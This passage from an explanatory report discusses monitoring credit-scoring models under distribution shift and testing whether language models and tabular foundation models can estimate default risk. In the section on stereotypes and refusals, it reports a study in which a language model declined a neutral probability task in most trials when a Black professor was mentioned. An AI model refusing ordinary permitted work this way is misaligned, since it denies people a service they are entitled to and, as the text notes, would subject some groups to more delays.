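Other methods estimate how accurate the model is now. Importance weighting takes past borrowers, whose outcomes are known, and gives more weight to those who resemble new applicants. In the PSI example, each past borrower in the riskiest band would count twice and each of the others 0.89 times. The lender can then calculate the AUC, or any other measure, from the weighted borrowers. With many features, the classifier test can supply the weights. If it gives a past borrower's file an 80% chance of being new, that borrower gets a weight of 0.80/0.20 = 4. This method also assumes that people with the same file have the same risk as before.

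A second approach uses the model's own probabilities. If the model predicts repayment for 100 applicants who each have a 20% risk, about 80 of those predictions should be right. But this assumes that the 20% is still accurate, which is what the lender wants to find out.

A third method, optimal transport, pairs new files with old ones so that the total difference within pairs is small, then gives each new file the outcome of the old file it is paired with. It assumes that the recorded features have changed but the outcomes have not. That assumption makes sense if, for instance, a fault in the data feed has altered the records.

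*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the assumption is wrong, using a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. The researchers simulated two changes and estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The table shows the average error of these estimates.

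| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users were inactive | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A data fault recorded half of users as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the change it assumes, but in the other two cases it did worse than assuming no change. A lender could also choose the wrong method if a fault in a bank's data feed deleted paychecks from applicants' files. Importance weighting would treat these applicants like past borrowers who really had stopped receiving pay, most of whom had lost their jobs.

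Leest and colleagues propose keeping records of faults in the data system. The analyst can then reproduce each fault in old data with known outcomes, and adjust for changes in the population separately. Doing so generally improved the estimates, but they had introduced the faults themselves and so knew what to look for.

### When risk rises but applicants look the same

Suppose everyone's risk doubles but the applications stay the same. The lender from the earlier example still gives 1,725 of 10,000 applicants an estimate of 10% or more. The actual default rate rises from 17.4% to 34.8% among those applicants, and from 2.4% to 4.8% among the others. Of the 8,275 people the lender approves, 400 will default instead of 200.

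Higher inflation or interest rates can make it harder for people to repay while the measured population stays stable, as Du Pisanie and colleagues point out. In such a case, apart from chance variation, the PSI is zero, the classifier is right half the time, and the models disagree no more than before. Every importance weight is 1, so the estimated accuracy is the same as the old accuracy. A better test of the same files would not help, because the files do not reflect the change.

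Pullu and colleagues tested this on 20 artificial streams of data in which the features keep the same distribution while their relation to the outcome changes. The PSI and similar measures, applied to each feature, detected none of the changes in four of the five types of stream, and detected them in the fifth only because of a flaw in how the stream was generated. Kernel tests detected the changes in all five types, but they used the true outcome of every case, which a lender doesn't have for a year. Substituting the model's predictions would not help, because they depend only on the files.

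### First missed payments

The earliest evidence of such a change comes from missed first payments, which Upstart's index also uses. Suppose 1% of new borrowers normally miss the first payment. A lender with 8,275 new loans would expect about 83 missed payments, and the number would usually fall between 65 and 101 by chance. If the rate doubled, the lender would see about 166 within a month or two.

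If 1% of borrowers normally miss their first payment, a lender that makes 500 loans a month would expect 5 missed first payments. The chance of 10 or more in a normal month is 3%, so 10 is a reasonable level for an alarm. But if the rate doubled, the number would reach 10 in only slightly more than half of months. For a group with 20 new borrowers, the count would show almost nothing about whether the rate had changed.

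The lender also has to compare loans of the same age. If it doubles its lending, the share of all its loans that are behind on payments falls at first, because the new borrowers have not had time to fall behind.

Early missed payments predict defaults only if the usual link between the two still holds. Suppose 40% of borrowers who miss the first payment eventually default, so 83 missed payments normally lead to about 33 defaults. During a government shutdown, another 83 borrowers miss the payment because their pay is late, and 1% of them default. A lender that applies the usual 40% to all 166 would predict 66 defaults, but only about 34 would occur. A month that ends on a Sunday, as November 2025 did, can cause the same error.

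When a lender agrees to pause a borrower's payments, one dataset may record the loan as current and another as delinquent, so pauses can distort the count of missed payments in either direction. During the pandemic, American law required lenders that granted a pause to keep reporting the loan as current if the borrower had been up to date before. Someone monitoring credit files would have seen few missed payments even if many borrowers couldn't pay. The FHFA's mortgage figures, by contrast, count borrowers who have stopped paying under such a plan as delinquent.

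A lender can reduce these errors by recording pauses separately and checking how many borrowers catch up the following month. The check delays the warning by a month, and a six-month pause provides little evidence about repayment until it ends.

### Explaining a decline once the outcomes are in

Once a lender knows the full outcomes, it can investigate what kind of change occurred. Banks often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic to monitor how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. For each cut-off, they compare the share of defaulters and the share of repayers whom the model rates as riskier than the cut-off. The KS statistic is the largest gap between these shares at any cut-off. If a cut-off flags 60% of defaulters and 15% of repayers, the gap at that cut-off is 45 percentage points.

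Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes four steps for explaining a fall in this statistic:

1. Resample the loans many times to check that the fall is larger than chance would produce and exceeds the bank's limit, such as 20%.
2. Remove loan products that exist in only one of the periods, and weight the old loans to match the new mix of products. If most of the fall disappears, stop.
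3. Weight the old loans again so that the borrowers' features match the new ones, using a classifier. If this explains the rest, the new borrowers are harder to tell apart and the model itself may be sound.
4. Treat any large fall that remains as a sign that the model no longer fits.

In one simulation, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers, and the KS statistic fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Weighting the old borrowers to match the new ones gave 20.7%, so the change in borrowers explained the fall. In another simulation, the features stayed the same but predicted default less well, and the statistic fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Weighting the old borrowers gave 75.4%, almost the same as before, which correctly indicated that the problem was the model and not a change in borrowers.

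Wang tested the framework only on simulated data, and one result raises doubts about the third step. In the second simulation, the old and new features were identical by construction, so the classifier should have been unable to tell them apart, with an AUC of about 0.5. Its AUC was 0.644, and it may have been fitting chance patterns in the sample. Wang treats 0.644 as close to uninformative, but a bank that got this result from real loans could easily conclude that its borrowers had changed.

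The framework also starts only when the ranking gets worse, so it would probably have found nothing to explain in the LendingClub loans, where the default rate rose but the AUC held steady. The audit by Shoeibi and colleagues covers this case because it checks calibration as well as ranking. They fixed its thresholds and rules before running the official tests, which made it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards. If ranking is stable and an intercept correction removes most of the error, they suggest considering recalibration before retraining, but they did not test whether following this advice leads to better decisions.

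The audit also compares how strongly each feature is related to default in 2013 and in 2016. For numerical features, the strength of this relation changed 2.5 times as much between the two years as between random halves of the data, which is borderline under the rules. By a different measure, the ratio was 4.8. So the features' relation to default may have changed somewhat, even though the ranking held up.

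The audit could still miss a moderate change, since it detected only the largest of the artificial changes described earlier. Altering 4.6% of the 2016 loan outcomes increased a refitted model's advantage in AUC by only 0.02 on average, well short of the 0.05 that counted as a detection.

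## Can language models supply the missing context?

A conventional credit model has no column for a government shutdown, so it treats a federal worker whose pay is late like anyone else with a missing paycheck. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, including reports of past shutdowns and descriptions of doctors' careers. They can often explain why a borrower's file looks the way it does. A lender also needs them to turn that explanation into a probability close to the real default rate.

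### From a record to a risk score

An early test of this used American census records. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), 17 language models estimated whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers wrote each person's age, occupation, education and other facts as a list of short sentences, followed by a question with two possible answers, A and B. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so if A stands for "above $50,000", the score is:

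P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

They averaged the scores from both answer orders, because models tend to favour one position. In a second version, they asked for a probability between 0 and 1. The table shows results for three models trained to act as assistants. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual shares across ten bands of predictions.

| Model | AUC, A or B | Calibration error, A or B | AUC, asked for a number | Calibration error, asked for a number |
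|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 24 points | 0.83 | 5 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.86 | 16 points | 0.84 | 10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | 27 points | 0.84 | 25 points |

A logistic regression fitted to 1.5 million records had an AUC of 0.79, and boosted decision trees had 0.90. The language models ranked people better than the logistic regression without learning from any of those records. Their probabilities were much less well calibrated than those of the two conventional models, which both had calibration errors of 3 points or less.

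Income is a favourable test for language models because a lot of ordinary text implies that surgeons earn more than cashiers. They did worse than logistic regression at predicting who had recently moved house. Default may be more like moving house, since both often follow events that the record doesn't show.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, ran a broader test with 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets. The median AUC was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.82 for the larger GPT-4o. For many tasks, the probabilities were either too high or too low at every level of risk, even when the models ranked cases well. A lender could correct much of this error by multiplying everyone's odds by one factor, as it would after a label shift, but it would need a good estimate of the overall default rate.

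A model's success on one task was a poor guide to its success on another. Differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC, and the rest was between tasks on the same dataset. A model's ability to predict income from a loan file is therefore little reason to trust its predictions of default. The models' estimates of their own performance were also unreliable. The spread of a model's scores across people was a better indicator, and a lender can check it before anyone defaults.

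### Tests on loans

In the few direct tests on lending, language models have done worse than conventional models. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) gave three small language models loan applications without examples of past outcomes. Their AUCs were between 0.61 and 0.67, compared with 0.73 for boosted decision trees. Combining the trees with the best language model lowered the AUC to 0.70.

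Examples don't seem to be enough for a language model to match a conventional classifier. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026), a small study of credit-card default, a language model shown a few past cases had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a random forest. The language model did identify 47% of the defaulters, more than any other single model.

The wording of the prompt may also matter. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) first prompted a GPT model to act as a borrower with a given credit profile and predict its own repayment. The AUC was 0.505, almost the same as chance. Most people who take out a loan expect to repay it, so a model that imitates borrowers accurately could still predict repayment poorly.

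These tests provide little evidence about missing context, though. The conventional models were trained on many loans of the same kind as the test loans, the conditions in which they work best. The language models were given loan files but no news about the borrowers' employers or the economy. No published study appears to have given a current language model that month's news and compared it with a lender's own model on loans made during a sudden change. There is also a lack of evidence on whether language models can estimate default rates for small occupations.

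### Using a stated base rate

If someone supplies the right base rate, the best current models can do the arithmetic. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on problems with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. In one set, a test flagged 90% of true cases and 10% of the others, so the chance that a flagged case was true was 8.3%, 50% or 79.4%, depending on the base rate. The answers of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed with the base rate almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

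Small or older models had more trouble when the numbers came in a short story. In a pilot with four such problems, GPT-4o mini was off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30.

A model can also give the base rate the wrong weight when the rest of the evidence isn't numerical. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), six openly available models were given the base rates of human and AI writing, then judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The models adjusted their log-odds for the base rate too little before they were trained as assistants, and most adjusted them too much afterward. A loan file with a long explanation from the borrower may be closer to this task than to Jhang's problems.

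It is harder for a lender to know which base rate applies. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) points out that a prediction from general knowledge alone can't reflect what is peculiar to one population, which a few local examples can reveal. For example, doctors who apply to an expensive online lender may default more often than doctors in general.

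Giving a language model comparable cases can make its estimates much better. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the success rates of other agents. Their calibration errors were only 1.6 to 4.1 points. A lender could similarly supply its default rates for related occupations, but these cybersecurity results don't show how well this would work for borrowers.

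### Models pretrained on invented tables

Another kind of pretrained model works with tables instead of text. The best known is TabPFN, which learned from millions of artificial datasets. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, explain how such models learn:

1. A program invents a random causal mechanism, in which some variables affect others.
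2. It uses the mechanism to generate a table and picks one column as the outcome.
3. The neural network receives some rows with their outcomes and predicts the hidden outcomes of the other rows.
4. The program adjusts the network to reduce its errors, then repeats the process with a new mechanism.

After this training, the network stays fixed. A lender gives it a table *D* of past loans and a new applicant's features *x*, and it returns an approximation of P(*y*|*x*, *D*), the probability of default given both. In theory, this probability is an average of the predictions of all the mechanisms the program could have invented, with more weight on those that fit the lender's loans. When the lender has few loans, the estimate depends heavily on patterns that are common in the artificial tables, much as partial pooling depends on other groups.

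Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The newest pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, did best on average, and their advantage was largest when there were few loans or defaults were rare. The tests used cross-validation, so the held-back loans came from the same population as the others. Baesens and colleagues also warn that calibration can suffer if real borrowers differ systematically from the artificial data the models were pretrained on.

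Calibration can be a problem even in artificial data. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) simulated patients whose true risks were known. With an outcome rate of 3% and 3,000 past cases, TabICLv2 predicted an average risk of about 2.3% to 2.4%. One possible cause is a fixed setting that makes its predictions more extreme. With at least 1,000 cases, TabPFN-3.5 predicted the average risk about as accurately as a logistic regression designed for rare outcomes.

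*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) adapts TabPFN to data that drift. Every row of its artificial training tables belongs to a time period, and some causal links grow stronger or weaker from one period to the next. A second random mechanism controls these changes, so the network learns to detect trends and extend them. For example, if debt had become a stronger predictor of default each year, the network could predict an even stronger link next year.

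On 18 datasets, this version had an average AUC of 0.832 on later periods, compared with 0.786 for the best alternative. Eight of the datasets were artificial, which may have favoured a method trained on artificial drift.

The method needs a time label for each case and some sign of the change in past data. In the first month of a travel ban, there is no trend to extend. A model trained on artificial tables also has no information about what a column means, so "federal worker" is just another column of zeros and ones. These models can help a lender with few loans, but they can't supply knowledge about shutdowns.

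### Forecasting contests

The best evidence that language models can reason about current events comes from forecasting contests. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, most of which are built on language models. The table, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), shows the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

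| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. But the professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the tie depended on using the best ones.

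Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone and has new topical questions each week. In the summer of 2025, a bot run by Metaculus came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. On 20 August 2026, other bots were first, fourth and fifth in a later contest (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). When that contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

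A third comparison, ForecastBench, includes "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were probably as accurate as this group. A critique, *The copier line*, notes that for some questions ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, which is the probability implied by people's bets. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price, and none clearly beat it.

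### Why borrowers are different

There is no market price for whether a particular translator will repay her loan, and there are no news reports about her, while there may be hundreds about an election or a company's sales. The facts that would change the estimate, such as whether her main client is about to leave, are mostly private. If two applicants have identical files and nobody asks them anything further, a language model cannot tell them apart any better than a conventional model can.

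Contest organisers also publish the outcome of every question, usually within months, so developers can see what works. A lender waits a year or more to learn whether borrowers repay, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

A lender could still use a forecasting system for events that many borrowers share. Suppose unpaid federal workers have a 1% risk of default if Congress grants back pay and a 15% risk if it doesn't, and the system gives back pay a 95% chance. Each worker's risk is then:

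0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 15% = 1.7%

Because these workers all depend on the same vote, their default rate will be about 1% or about 15%, never 1.7%. A lender with 10,000 such loans would need to be able to survive 1,500 defaults, even though 100 is far more likely.

### Stereotypes and refusals

General knowledge about groups can become a stereotype. In the census test, the two worst models gave Black people income scores that averaged 0.13 and 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. Most of the other models had much smaller gaps, and some of the untuned versions erred in the opposite direction. Cruz and colleagues recommend a full fairness audit before anyone uses such scores for important decisions.

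Asking a model whether stereotyping is fair does not replace an audit. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with questions about whether a man or a woman who performed surgery was a doctor. Psychologists had already found this "hypocrisy" in people, who condemn others for judging by a group's base rate and then do it themselves.

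Even a true generalisation can mislead. For example, if musicians' files already reflect the risk associated with their job, raising their estimated risk because of that job counts the same risk twice.

One reply is to use partial pooling with the language model's estimate in place of the overall default rate, so that real outcomes can outweigh it. Suppose a lender has no loans to midwives, the model estimates their default rate at 10%, and the lender gives this estimate the weight of 50 borrowers. After 200 loans to midwives with 4 defaults, the new estimate would be (4 + 5) / (200 + 50) = 3.6%. If the model's estimate had been 2.5%, the new estimate would be 2.1%. The lender could choose the weight by checking how close the model comes for occupations whose default rates it already knows. But outcomes can correct the estimate only if the lender approves some midwives.

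A model may also refuse to answer. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models estimated which urn a chip came from, based partly on a report from a person described in the prompt. When that person was a Black male professor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave no answer in nine of ten direct trials and only a fragment in the other. If something similar happened with loan applications that mention race, some groups would face more delays and manual reviews than others.

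### Training dates and answers seen in advance

A language model's built-in knowledge ends where its training data end. Data from before October 2025 would have supported the view that the law guaranteed back pay after a shutdown, but would not have included the White House memo that disputed this. One remedy is to give the model current news. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI forecasters that place a general-purpose model inside a larger program with research tools. This works only if the relevant news exists and the program finds it.

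The opposite problem arises when an analyst tests a model on past events. If the test uses loans from the 2013 shutdown, the model's training text probably includes the fact that workers got their back pay. Telling the model to ignore the outcome doesn't reliably restore the estimate it would have made beforehand. When Jhang told models the outcome of an everyday situation and asked them to set it aside, four of them gave that outcome a slightly lower probability, on average, than they had without knowing it.

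The training text may also include the test loans, since many standard credit datasets have been public for years. This is less of a concern for models trained on artificial tables. Baesens and colleagues compared several table models, two of which had learned from real data. They checked those two and found little overlap with the test datasets and no sign of an advantage.

Forecasting contests avoid the problem because nobody knows the answers when the bots make their predictions. A lender could do the same by storing a language model's estimates for new applicants, made with and without that month's news, and later comparing them with repayments.

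### Reasons that nobody can check

American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. A language model can produce fluent reasons, but they may not be what determined its estimate. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* compared the models' explanations with the measured effect of each feature on their predictions, and the two often disagreed. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the estimate. In a pilot for the urn study, adding a sentence that warned against hedging moved one estimate from 0.5 to 1.0.

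*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) offers a partial answer and tests it on loan default, among other tasks. It rebuilds the probability from the effects of separate factors instead of relying on the model's own explanation. It measures these effects with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a factor over all possible orders of adding the factors.

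Suppose a model gives these estimates during a shutdown:

| Facts in the prompt | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 5% |
| Missing paycheck | 20% |
| Federal worker | 1% |
| Both | 1% |

Adding the missing paycheck first raises the estimate by 15 points, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is the average, +7.5. Adding federal employment lowers the estimate by 4 points if it comes first and by 19 if it comes second, so its value is −11.5. The starting estimate plus the two values equals the final estimate, 5 + 7.5 − 11.5 = 1.

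An auditor can now see how much weight the model gives each fact and challenge that weight. But the explanation implies that the missing paycheck raised this worker's risk by 7.5 points, when it made no difference for federal workers. The auditor needs the whole table to see this. The table shows how the model arrived at 1%, but checking whether 1% was right requires data on repayments.
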